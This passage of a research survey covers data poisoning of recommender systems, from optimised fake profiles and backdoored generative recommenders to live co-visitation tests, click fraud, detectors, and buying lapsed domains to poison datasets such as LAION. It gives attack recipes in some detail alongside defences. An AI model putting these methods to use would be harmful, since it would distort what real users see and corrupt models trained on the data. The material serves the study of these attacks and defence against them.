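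The average profile follows the majority's taste, which Ana shares, so it resembles her more closely than any genuine user does, even though the attacker knows nothing specific about her. Its similarity to Dev, who has the opposite taste, is −0.95, so it would not influence his recommendations. In a real catalogue of thousands of items, two users may have rated almost none of the same items, in which case the service can't compute a useful similarity between them. Using popular items as fillers in the fake profile makes an overlap more likely.

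### Choosing fake ratings by optimisation

These recipes do not take the service's algorithm into account. In an optimised attack, the attacker searches for the ratings that will promote the item most once the service has retrained its model. As is usual in data poisoning, this puts one optimisation (training the model) inside another (choosing the ratings). *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) formulates the problem for nearest-neighbour methods.

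Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, did so for matrix factorisation. Their attacker knows the service's algorithm, its settings and all the genuine ratings. The attack starts with random fake ratings and repeats three steps:

1. Train the recommender on the genuine and fake ratings together.
2. Calculate how a small change in each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal, such as a higher predicted rating for one film.
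3. Change the fake ratings in the most helpful direction and cut off any that exceed the permitted scale.

The second step is hard because the fake ratings affect the goal only through training. Li and colleagues used the fact that a fully trained model satisfies known equations. Let $v_j$ be the vector of item $j$, $u_i$ the vectors of everyone who rated it, $\tilde u$ the vector of one fake user among them and $r$ that user's rating. If the user vectors stay fixed, then

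$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial r} = \left(\lambda I + \sum_i u_i u_i^{\top}\right)^{-1} \tilde u ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty that keeps vectors small and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose each vector is a single number, $\lambda = 1$, and the squares of the raters' numbers add up to 9. A fake user whose number is 1 then moves the item's number by a tenth for every extra star. If the squares add up to 999, an extra star moves it by only a thousandth. Items with many ratings are therefore much harder to shift.

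The attack randomly chooses the items each fake user rates and optimises only the ratings. The attacker can also penalise changes to other recommendations to make the promotion less noticeable. In another version, Li and colleagues added random noise to each optimisation step so that the fake users mimic normal behaviour.

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) was the first to aim a data poisoning attack at the lists that matrix-factorisation systems show to users. A higher predicted rating doesn't help a seller if the product still doesn't make the list. The method estimates which users have the most influence on whether the service recommends the target item.

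### Deep recommenders

Deep recommenders pass user and item vectors through a neural network instead of only taking their dot product. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked one called NeuMF. They built the fake users one at a time with the help of a substitute model:

1. Add a fake user who gives the target item the top rating, and train the substitute to behave like a recommender that the attack has already compromised.
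2. Use the substitute to predict which other items this fake user would like.
3. Make the highest-scoring items the fillers, with ratings drawn from the usual range for each.
4. Reduce the chance of choosing the same fillers again, and start on the next fake user.

They tested the attack on two sets of film ratings and one of music listening. The fake users equalled 5% of the genuine ones, and each rated up to 30 fillers. The table gives the average hit ratio at 10 (the share of genuine users who see the item in their top ten) for randomly chosen target items:

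| Attack | MovieLens-100K | Last.fm | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.17% |
| Random | 0.78% | 2.16% | 0.69% |
| Bandwagon | 0.81% | 1.76% | 0.80% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.90% | 2.10% | 0.60% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.51% | 2.43% | 0.99% |

The optimised attack was the most effective on every dataset, but on Last.fm it was only slightly better than random profiles. The attack designed for matrix factorisation did worse than random profiles on MovieLens-1M, perhaps because NeuMF works differently.

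The large relative increases correspond to small absolute effects. Huang and colleagues report that their attack made unpopular Last.fm artists appear to about 52.6 times more users. The hit ratio, the share of users shown the target, rose from 0.03% to 1.61%, or about 11 of the 701 users. On MovieLens-100K, the attack used 47 fake accounts and got the average target film recommended to about 12 more people. Each user is shown ten of 1,682 films, so an average film has a hit ratio of about 0.6%. The attack raised the target films' hit ratio to about two and a half times that level.

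Most of the effect comes from the fake users rating the target item itself. When they did not automatically rate it on MovieLens-100K, the optimised attack reached only 0.64% and the other attacks achieved almost nothing. Complete data mattered less, as an attacker who saw only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M still reached 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who saw them all.

### Attacking an unknown model

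Huang and colleagues also changed the number of layers in the victim's network without telling the attacker, and the hit ratio on MovieLens-100K stayed at 1.50%. This was a mild test, since the victim was still a NeuMF model. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked models with quite different designs. Their attacker can collect the genuine interactions, for instance by scraping public profiles, but doesn't know which model the service uses.

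Xie and colleagues showed that profiles optimised against a single substitute model fit it too closely. Their method, SharpAP, adds a step in which it disturbs the substitute's parameters in the way that harms the attack most:

$$\min_{F}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^* + \delta).$$

Here $F$ is the set of fake profiles, $\theta^*$ is the substitute model's parameters after training on the poisoned data, and $\delta$ is a disturbance of length at most $\epsilon$. The loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the target items rank high. Profiles that still work after the worst such disturbance should depend less on the details of one model.

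The next table shows results on MovieLens-1M with 1% fake users. All the attacks used WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as the substitute model. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to RevAdv, an earlier optimised attack. BPR stands for Bayesian personalised ranking. The last three victim models learn from the network of links between users and items.

| Victim model | No attack | Li and colleagues | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
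|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.1% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

These figures are higher than those of Huang and colleagues partly because the measure is more generous. A user counts as a hit if any of five promoted films appears among the first 20 recommendations. Under LightGCN, 60 fake accounts increased the number of hits by about 135. Without SharpAP, the gain on the same model was about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

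Xie and colleagues also proved a bound on how poorly the attack can perform on the victim model. The proof assumes that the victim's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the substitute's. Real models can easily violate this assumption, because rotating all the user and item vectors together changes the parameters but leaves every dot product the same. Two models can therefore give identical recommendations even if their parameters are far apart. This makes the measured gains better evidence than the theorem that the attack transfers.

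### Recommenders that generate item identifiers

Some newer services use a recommender that resembles a language model. It represents each item by a short sequence of tokens, reads a user's history as one long sequence and generates the identifier of the next item. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) showed in *AlignPoison* that these recommenders can learn a kind of backdoor. The trigger is a popular item, and the attacker wants the model to recommend a target item to anyone who has just interacted with the trigger.

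The attacker injects fake histories that end with the trigger followed by the target. This works well even when all the earlier items are random. When 1% of the histories were fake, it raised the target's hit ratio at 10 by 43.3 percentage points on a dataset of Amazon industrial products. Fake histories that ended with the target but lacked the trigger raised it by 0.1 points. These measurements cover only users whose histories end with the trigger.

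AlignPoison improves the choice of earlier items by querying the recommender. It looks for short sequences after which the recommender already ranks the trigger highly, and prefers items that appear often in the recommender's answers. The fake histories then resemble paths that many real users take to the trigger. The table gives the rise in the hit ratio at 10, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Random items, 0.5% fake | AlignPoison, 0.5% fake | Random items, 1% fake | AlignPoison, 1% fake |
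|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing items carefully matters most when the attacker can inject little. In one test case, the poisoned model made a metal hose clamp its top recommendation after a digital caliper, although the clean model had not ranked the clamp in its top 50. Recommendations for users who had not just seen a trigger stayed about as accurate as before, with a small drop on MicroLens.

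The effect on the whole service depends on how common the trigger is. If 2% of histories end with it, a rise of 36.7 points among those users amounts to about 0.7 points across all users. The attacker also needs an interface that returns recommendations for invented histories, though on MicroLens about 100 queries worked nearly as well as an unlimited number.

Language models can also help to produce the attack. In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, agents built on language models attack recommenders that rely on item descriptions. Ning, Fan and Li (2026) examine backdoors in recommenders built on language models. A language model could also invent a customer, choose items that suit them and write matching reviews. Such fake profiles would help most against a detector that reads reviews. A program can already choose effective ratings without a language model,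 so a fair comparison would have to give both kinds of attacker the same number of accounts.

### Federated recommenders

In the systems described so far, a fake user influences an item's vector only through ratings and ordinary training. In a federated recommender, each client keeps its user's ratings and vector on the device, while the server holds the item vectors and combines the changes that clients propose to them. An attacker can therefore tamper with the item vectors more directly, and Wang and colleagues note that such a system is open to model poisoning as well as data poisoning.

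Suppose a popular film has the vector (0.9, 0.3) and the attacker's film has (−0.2, 0.1). For a user with the vector (1, 0.5), the films score 1.05 and −0.15. A fake client can propose adding (1.1, 0.2) to the attacker's film, scaled up to offset the server's averaging. If the server accepts the change, both films have the same vector and therefore the same score for every user. The attacker doesn't need to know any user's vector or ratings.

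PoisonFRS, a 2024 attack on federated recommender systems, uses fake clients that know only the item vectors the server sends out. Robust aggregation works poorly in these systems because most users never interact with most items. In a round with 1,000 clients, ten of them fake, four genuine clients might have rated the attacker's film while the other genuine clients propose no change to it. If the server takes the median over all 1,000 clients, the film's vector does not change, so the four genuine users' updates have no effect either. If it takes the median over only the clients that propose a change, the fake clients outnumber the genuine ones ten to four.

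### Finding fake profiles

The usual defence is to find fake users and delete them before training. Many detectors start from simple statistics. One of them, *rating deviation from mean agreement*, is

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|} \sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{c_i},$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. Giving five stars to a film that averages two adds 0.75 to the sum if the film has four ratings, but only 0.0075 if it has 400. The statistic therefore singles out people who disagree with the crowd about obscure items, as a fake user promoting an unpopular film must.

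Huang and colleagues fed five such statistics into a classifier to identify suspected fake users. A second stage found items to which many suspects had given the top rating, and cleared any suspect who had not given one of those items the top rating. On MovieLens-100K, the detector missed less than 6% of the fake users from the random, bandwagon and matrix-factorisation attacks, and it flagged at most 0.5% of genuine users.

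The detector missed 23 to 38% of the fake users in Huang and colleagues' own attack and flagged about 13% of genuine users. With 5% fake users, removing the flagged accounts meant deleting 36 of the 47 fake ones and about 122 of the 943 real ones. This reduced the hit ratio from 1.51% to 0.67%, still above the 0.25% without an attack. With 1% fake users, the optimised attack did no better than random profiles once the detector was in place. The tests also favoured the defender, who trained a separate classifier on labelled examples of each attack.

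False alarms matter more as the fake users become rarer. Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, studied attacks with as few as 0.35% fake users, who imitate the rating habits of real ones. Their detector, STOP, works as follows:

1. It links users who have rated enough of the same items.
2. It removes genuine users who have little connection to possible attackers, so that the few fakes are less outnumbered.
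3. It filters out accidental links and combines the remaining ones into a vector for each user.
4. It learns two spheres with the same centre and places normal users in the shell between them.

STOP flags a user when $(d - r_{\max})(d - r_{\min})$ is positive, where $d$ is the user's distance from the centre and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the radii of the spheres. This catches profiles that are too close to the centre as well as those too far from it.

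The next table shows results for 20 fake users among the 5,950 users in the team's version of MovieLens-1M. The attack, AUSH, trains one network to generate fake profiles and another to tell them apart from real ones. The last column converts the false-alarm rate into the number of real users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Fake users found | Genuine users flagged | Approximate number of genuine users flagged |
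|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 97.2% | 2.1% | 125 |
| CoDetector | 80.4% | 0.1% | 6 |
| DegreeSAD | 36.4% | 0.3% | 18 |
| FAP | 100% | 0.7% | 42 |
| GAD | 83.3% | 3.4% | 202 |
| STOP | 100% | 0.1% | 6 |

The detector CNN-BAG found nearly all the fake users but flagged six genuine users for every fake one. STOP found at least 97% of fake users in almost every test, with false-alarm rates of at most 1%. The main exception was an attack with only six fake users on FilmTrust, a smaller film dataset, where STOP found 71.3% of them and flagged no genuine users. Two other detectors found all the fake users in that test but flagged 1.4% and 4% of genuine users.

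A defence that detects one set of attacks well may fail against another. FAP, which spreads suspicion from a few seed accounts to others that rated the same items, found every AUSH profile in the table. When Zhang and colleagues applied FAP to AlignPoison and allowed it to flag 1% of genuine users, it found between 0 and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would find. The two studies used different datasets and recommenders, but a platform can't know in advance which kind of attack it will face. The attacks in Feng and colleagues' comparison were not designed to evade STOP. The time and memory that STOP needs also grow with the square of the number of users, a serious obstacle for a service with millions of them.

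An attacker may also add items to existing users' histories instead of creating accounts, as in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attack first trains a copy of the recommender on its responses to queries. It then chooses items that promote the target item in this copy and often appear with it in real histories. To promote running headphones, for example, it would add sports headphones rather than a smart speaker. On MovieLens-1M, the attack added ten items to each of 60 users' histories. Most of each history is still genuine, so a detector designed to find entirely fake profiles has less evidence to detect. However, the attacker has to gain control of what those users' accounts record.

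### Training with disturbed vectors

A defender who can't identify the fake users can try to make the model less sensitive to them. *Adversarial training* for recommenders disturbs the user and item vectors during training and teaches the model to rank well despite the disturbance. If $L(\Theta)$ is the normal loss for the vectors $\Theta$, the new loss is

$$L(\Theta) + \lambda\, L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta'\| \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta').$$

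The program finds the disturbance to the vectors, of length at most $\epsilon$, that damages the rankings most, then adjusts the vectors to reduce that damage. Fake profiles also do harm by shifting vectors, so they should do less damage to a model trained this way. The defence needs no examples of attacks, but unlike PORE, it provides no certified guarantee.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified recommender with one item in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024). After some ordinary training, one further round of adversarial training gave a lower error than another ordinary round, both with and without fake users. This holds only if the perturbation size $\epsilon$ is small compared with the magnitude of the user's vector. A single $\epsilon$ for everyone is therefore too large for some users or needlessly small for others.

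Their method, PamaCF, sets a separate limit for each user:

$$\epsilon_u = \rho \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\|u\| - m}{m}\right),$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of the user's vector, $m$ is the average length over all users and $\rho$ is a setting common to everyone. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $m = 4$ and $\rho = 0.9$, users with vectors of length 2, 4 and 8 get limits of about 0.34, 0.45 and 0.66.

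The experiments promoted unpopular items that no user would have seen in their top 50 without an attack. This table gives the share of users who saw them under attack when the recommender used matrix factorisation:

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Same limit for all users | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
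| Gowalla, Huang and colleagues | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.010% |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.028% |
| Yelp2018, Huang and colleagues | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.135% |
| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | 0.045% |

Gowalla records the places that people visited, and Yelp2018 records interactions with businesses. Rev is another optimised attack. Adversarial training with one limit for everyone made three of the four attacks on Gowalla more successful, so it is not a safe default. PamaCF helped in all eight cases. The paper gives PamaCF's average advantage over the best competing defence as 44.92% in the introduction but 49.92% in the results.

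The attacks were weak even without a defence. The strongest one on Gowalla reached about one user in 400, and PamaCF reduced this to about one in 1,300. The attackers had no access to the victim's model and did not adapt their profiles to adversarial training, so the table does not show how well an attacker who adapts would do.

PamaCF also improved recommendations when there was no attack. On clean Gowalla data, the top 20 recommendations contained 13.5% of the places users later visited, compared with 11.4% for ordinary training. Operators therefore have a reason to use the method even if attacks are rare. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

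### What stored data leaves out

In these experiments, researchers add fake profiles or histories to a stored dataset, retrain a model and count how often the target appears in its recommendation lists, which no users see. On a real service, people who watch a bad film because of a fake promotion may give it one star, and the next round of training will lower its ranking again. If the service learns only from clicks, theirs may raise the film further. The MovieLens and Amazon datasets contain neither reaction, so an offline hit ratio can't show whether a promotion would fade or grow.

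Preparing the data also removes information, users and places that matter on a live service. Huang and colleagues treated every rating as a sign of interest, so one star counted the same as five. Xie and colleagues removed Gowalla users and places with fewer than 15 interactions. New accounts and new products are common on a real platform, and fake accounts are often new. A detector can look more reliable if the test includes few genuine users with short histories, because it might mistake such users for fakes.

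Platforms have information about their accounts that these datasets lack. Huang and colleagues had no access to users' registration details or social connections, so they had to detect fake users from ratings alone. A platform may notice that 50 accounts with ordinary tastes were registered from one device in one afternoon. Such checks could stop an attack that every detector in the laboratory missed. They are less useful when the attacker pays real people a small fee per rating, a practice that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

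The cost of accounts may decide whether an attack is worthwhile. With 5% fake users, Huang and colleagues' attack needed between two and eight fake accounts for each additional person who saw the item in their top ten. At a hypothetical $1 per account, the seller would pay $2 to $8 for each of those people, whether or not they clicked on the item. If a shop counted only ratings from verified purchases, the attacker would also have to buy the filler items. Thirty fillers at $10 each would add $300 per profile, unless the attacker could return or resell them. The optimised attacks limit the number of accounts and ratings but assume that every rating costs the same, so their best profiles may not be the best value for an attacker who has to pay for them.

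## Manipulation observed and tested on live recommendation services

Two research teams generated false visits on live sites such as YouTube and Taobao and watched for changes in the recommendation lists. Other evidence comes from companies that publish some of what their fraud detectors find.

Both teams concentrated on "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. These lists depend on *co-visits*, which occur when one person views two items in the same session.

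### Why little-visited pages are easiest to influence

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, start from a formula that Google had published for YouTube. The similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\, w_j},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the items' total visits. On the page of item $j$, $w_j$ is the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore depends on $w_{ij}/w_i$, the share of a candidate's visits that it has in common with that page.

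Suppose the last item on the page's list has a share of $p$. An item with $w$ visits and no previous link to the page takes its place after $m$ false co-visits if

$$\frac{m}{w+m} > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > \frac{p\,w}{1-p}.$$

The table applies this to two invented pages:

| Page | Last item on its list | Visits to the promoted item | False co-visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,000 visits, 10 of them shared (1%) | 1,000 | 11 |
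| Quiet | The same | 100,000 | 1,011 |
| Busy | 10,000 visits, 2,000 of them shared (20%) | 1,000 | 251 |

An obscure item is easier to push up recommendation lists because each false visit makes up a larger share of its total. A popular page's list is harder to get onto because the items already there tend to share many visits with the page, but a place on a less popular page's list reaches fewer people. YouTube limited the advantage of obscure items by excluding those below a minimum number of visits. Amazon's published formula used the square root of $w_i w_j$, which reduces the advantage without removing it.

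### The 2017 tests on five services

Yang and colleagues tested YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each service they picked 40 items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. To demote an item, they promoted lower-ranked items until those pushed it off the list. They spent about a week estimating quantities the services kept hidden, then three weeks generating false co-visits from a single computer. For the services where they give a rate, it was about 2,400 to 3,000 co-visits per 12 hours.

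The lists took 24 to 48 hours to respond. Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that they waited 48 to 72 hours after adding the co-visits before examining the results. A promotion succeeded on a page if the item appeared in that page's list, and a demotion succeeded if the item disappeared from it.

The attack worked best on YouTube. After three weeks, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and over half of the attempted promotions and demotions succeeded. Yang and colleagues chose pages with 500 to 10,000 views because targeting very popular ones would have taken more computing power than they had. The pages where a promoted video appeared had just over 600,000 past views in total, or roughly 3,000 each. The team did not measure how many people later saw the recommendations or clicked on them.

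On eBay, the team attempted fewer pages and succeeded on a smaller fraction of them. eBay did not show an item's view count, so some false visits went to pages where the attack failed. eBay also gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors. Amazon's lists changed too, but Amazon showed view-based lists only for products with very few recent sales. Once sales rose, it switched to a list based on purchases, which would have been expensive to fake. The team's results exclude products whose lists switched.

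On Yelp, a promoted restaurant entered the lists of more than 20 others on average. Some entries never moved, and the team suspected they were paid placements. On LinkedIn, a promoted profile gained a place on about 15 additional pages. These counts cannot be used to rank the services by vulnerability, because the team had about 100,000 videos to choose from on YouTube but only about 4,000 restaurants on Yelp and 1,200 profiles on LinkedIn.

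Yang and colleagues also tested YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 accounts they had created. As they added more false co-visits, YouTube recommended the promoted video to more of these accounts.

The experiments altered what real users saw, and Yang and colleagues knew of no way to avoid this. They judged the risk very low, although the LinkedIn tests moved real people's profiles up and down. They kept the tests small, reported the weakness to the companies and confirmed that the work was exempt from review by their university's ethics board.

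One remedy is for the service to show view counts only in ranges. In a test on an artificial network of 100,000 items, ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer calculate where to direct the false visits. Another remedy is to give more weight to registered users, as eBay apparently did. An attacker would then need many accounts, which a platform has other ways to detect.

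### False visits from other people's browsers

*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) examined an attack that sends fake visits from real people's browsers, since a platform may detect thousands of fake visits from one computer. Someone who controls a public Wi-Fi point or a proxy server can alter unencrypted web pages that pass through it. For example, they can alter a news page so that it makes a reader's browser open a video in the background. The video service then records a visit from a real person, who may be logged in. Encrypting the video site does not prevent this, because the attacker alters a different page.

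The team altered pages only on a private router, for a few of its own accounts, and used scripts to generate the other visits, so it did not interfere with the public's browsing. It paired each item it wanted to promote with a similar item whose recommendation list did not yet include it, then repeatedly viewed both in the same session. The tests lasted a week, except for a two-week test with a logged-in account on the app market run by the Chinese company 360.

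| Service | Anonymous visits: list changed for everyone | Logged-in visits: list changed for that account |
|---|---|---|
| 360 app market | 41 of 50 pairs | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average for nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The anonymous results matter most to a seller because one success changes the list for every visitor, while a success in the last column affects only the account that made the false visits. An attacker who controlled a busy network could still reach many people by manipulating their accounts one at a time.

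The YouTube results fit the calculation that pages with few views are easier to manipulate. The pages in the anonymous test averaged 2.4 million views, but the seven whose recommendation lists changed averaged 75,700. Popular items were less protected in the 360 market, where the chosen apps averaged 18 million downloads and those whose lists changed averaged 14 million.

Manipulation affected homepages differently from item pages. On YouTube, the team added false views to nine accounts. The promoted videos appeared more often on the homepages of accounts whose viewing history the team had first deleted, so a long history of real viewing seems to weaken the effect of false views. On Taobao, none of 50 promoted products reached the homepage list. The team concluded that Taobao was using this list for products it wanted to promote itself.

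In another YouTube test, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each pair. This changed the public list for 15 of 100 pairs, compared with 7 for anonymous viewing. Zhang and colleagues call the method much more effective, but with only 100 pairs in each test, the difference could be due to chance.

Neither team reports a comparison group of similar items that it did not manipulate. Recommendation lists change constantly, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately paired similar items, so some might have appeared in each other's lists anyway. The lack of a comparison group casts serious doubt on a result of seven in 100, but much less on one of 41 in 50.

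The two teams' results for Yelp also conflict. Yang and colleagues used several registered accounts for three weeks and switched to other pages when an attempt failed. Zhang and colleagues kept to fixed pairs for one week. Yelp may also have improved its defences between the two studies.

Zhang and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2019, and Yang and colleagues presented theirs in early 2017. By then Google had described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how easy these services are to manipulate in 2026. The tests do show that large commercial services changed public recommendations in response to false visits while their defences were running.

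### Click fraud on Taobao

Fraudsters on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, use fake clicks to promote poor products. In what Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, a group of accounts clicks on several popular products and one poor product. These shared clicks link the products, so the recommender may start showing the poor one to genuine customers of the popular ones. Their paper, *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, was the first to study how to detect this attack.

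Each click looks ordinary on its own, so detectors look for groups. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, some of whom worked at Alibaba, treat the clicks as a network that links accounts to products. Their detector, GFDN, combines three kinds of evidence:

1. It finds dense parts of the network, called $(\alpha, \beta)$-cores. In a (2, 5)-core, every account has clicked on at least two of the products in the core, and every product has clicks from at least five of its accounts.
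2. It groups accounts that behave alike, since fraudsters tend to work in teams or run many accounts.
3. It adds other information about accounts and products, such as the number of purchases.

A neural network then estimates the probability that each click is fraudulent. Yu and colleagues tested GFDN on 3.1 million Taobao clicks, made by about a million accounts on 382,000 products, and on a smaller public dataset from a fraud-detection competition. In the table, precision is the share of flagged clicks that were fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent clicks that the method flagged. RICD is Li and colleagues' earlier method.

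| Method | Precision, Taobao | Recall, Taobao | Precision, public data | Recall, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Flag every click in the best core | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| GFDN | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |

The Taobao figures probably overstate how well GFDN would do on all the platform's clicks. Only about 4% of the clicks had labels, and the test used a tenth of those. Fraud made up 15% of the labelled clicks, so the reported precision and recall imply that GFDN wrongly flagged about 1.4% of legitimate clicks. If all the unlabelled clicks were legitimate, fraud would make up only 0.62% of the total, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. Undiscovered fraud among the unlabelled clicks would raise the precision.

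The team's labelling method also made the test easier. The team counted a click as normal if the account or product had no other clicks, and such a click could hardly resemble the work of a group. Some fraud labels came from experts who examined dense parts of the network, the same parts GFDN searches. The team labelled some of these clicks as attacks even when the experts were not fully convinced. A third source was more reliable, because the team hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under its own rules and so knew which clicks were false, but those attacks followed patterns the team already had in mind.

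*eFraudCom* (2022) describes a prototype fraud detector for Taobao and reports that existing industrial systems lose accuracy as fraudsters change their methods, because those systems learn from fraud already caught. The prototype relies more on examples of normal behaviour, which changes less. In a case study on Taobao data, it continued to work after fraud patterns changed.

Yu and colleagues say that GFDN helps Taobao find more attacks at lower cost, but their measurements come from stored data, and they do not report how many recommendations the false clicks had changed. It is plausible that the clicks changed some, because anonymous visits altered some Taobao lists in the web-injection study. However, the products whose lists changed in that study had sold fewer than one unit on average, whereas the fraudsters attach their products to popular ones. Alibaba could measure the effect by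 removing the flagged clicks, recalculating the lists and counting the differences.

### Fraud that pays without a recommendation

Fake activity can also earn money without changing any recommendation. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay musicians according to their share of all streams. Suppose a service has 99 million genuine streams and $1 million to distribute. Someone who uploads songs and has bots play them a million times receives 1% of the money, or $10,000, at the expense of the other musicians.

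The French service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on this kind of fraud. In *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), it said that up to 70% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports Deezer's later figure for 2025 as up to 85%, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue.

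Most of the fraudulent streams that Deezer detected were of music not generated by AI. AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of all streams. Even if 85% of those were fraudulent, the fraudulent ones would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the detected fraud.

The 85% figure is also hard to interpret because Deezer removes AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, which reduces genuine listening and so raises the fraudulent share of streams. If a track has 85 bot streams and 15 genuine ones, the share is 85%. If recommendations had brought it another 70 genuine streams, the share would be 50% with the same number of bot streams. The increase from 70% to 85% could reflect more fraud, better detection or less genuine listening. Both percentages are maximums rather than averages, and both depend on Deezer's own detector, so they exclude any fraud it misses.

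Deezer's policy of removing AI-generated songs from its automated and curated playlists helps to separate royalty fraud from manipulated recommendations. A Deezer researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that about 70% of streams of these songs were fraudulent after the company had removed them. Those streams cannot have depended on Deezer recommending the songs. For the rest of the catalogue, the published figures do not show whether false streams affect recommendations. Bots that mix the songs their operators are paid to stream with popular ones, to look like ordinary listeners, could create the same false links as the click groups on Taobao.

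Fake reviews can also mislead shoppers directly. If a product has 40 reviews that average 3.5 stars, 20 false five-star reviews raise the average to 4.0 for everyone who opens the page, even if the recommender ignores ratings. If the recommender learns from ratings, the false reviews may also change who sees the product. The number of deleted reviews therefore does not measure how many recommendations they had altered.

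Yu and colleagues also tested GFDN on false ratings, using two datasets of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders to which they had added fake accounts. GFDN found every fake account, and 80% of the accounts it flagged in one dataset and 86% in the other were fake. These results are therefore closer to the laboratory tests of simulated profiles than to evidence about fake reviews in real shops.

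## Web-scraped datasets and open-participation training runs in practice

Fake clicks reach a recommender as soon as the service records them, but poisoned web content must enter a dataset and get through the developer's filters before a model trains on it. Most laboratory studies skip these steps and add the poisoned content directly to the training data.

### Buying lapsed domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to get chosen material into well-known datasets. One exploits how maintainers distribute large image collections. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains lapse when their owners stop paying for them. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put new pictures at the old addresses,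 and later users will download them with the original captions.

At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M cost no more than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 pictures. The table shows how much of six datasets an attacker could have controlled for $1,000:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on lapsed domains | Share controllable for $1,000 | Approximate number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
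| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79% for ten datasets, which does not quite match its table. Either way, the shares are larger than those used successfully in many laboratory attacks. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

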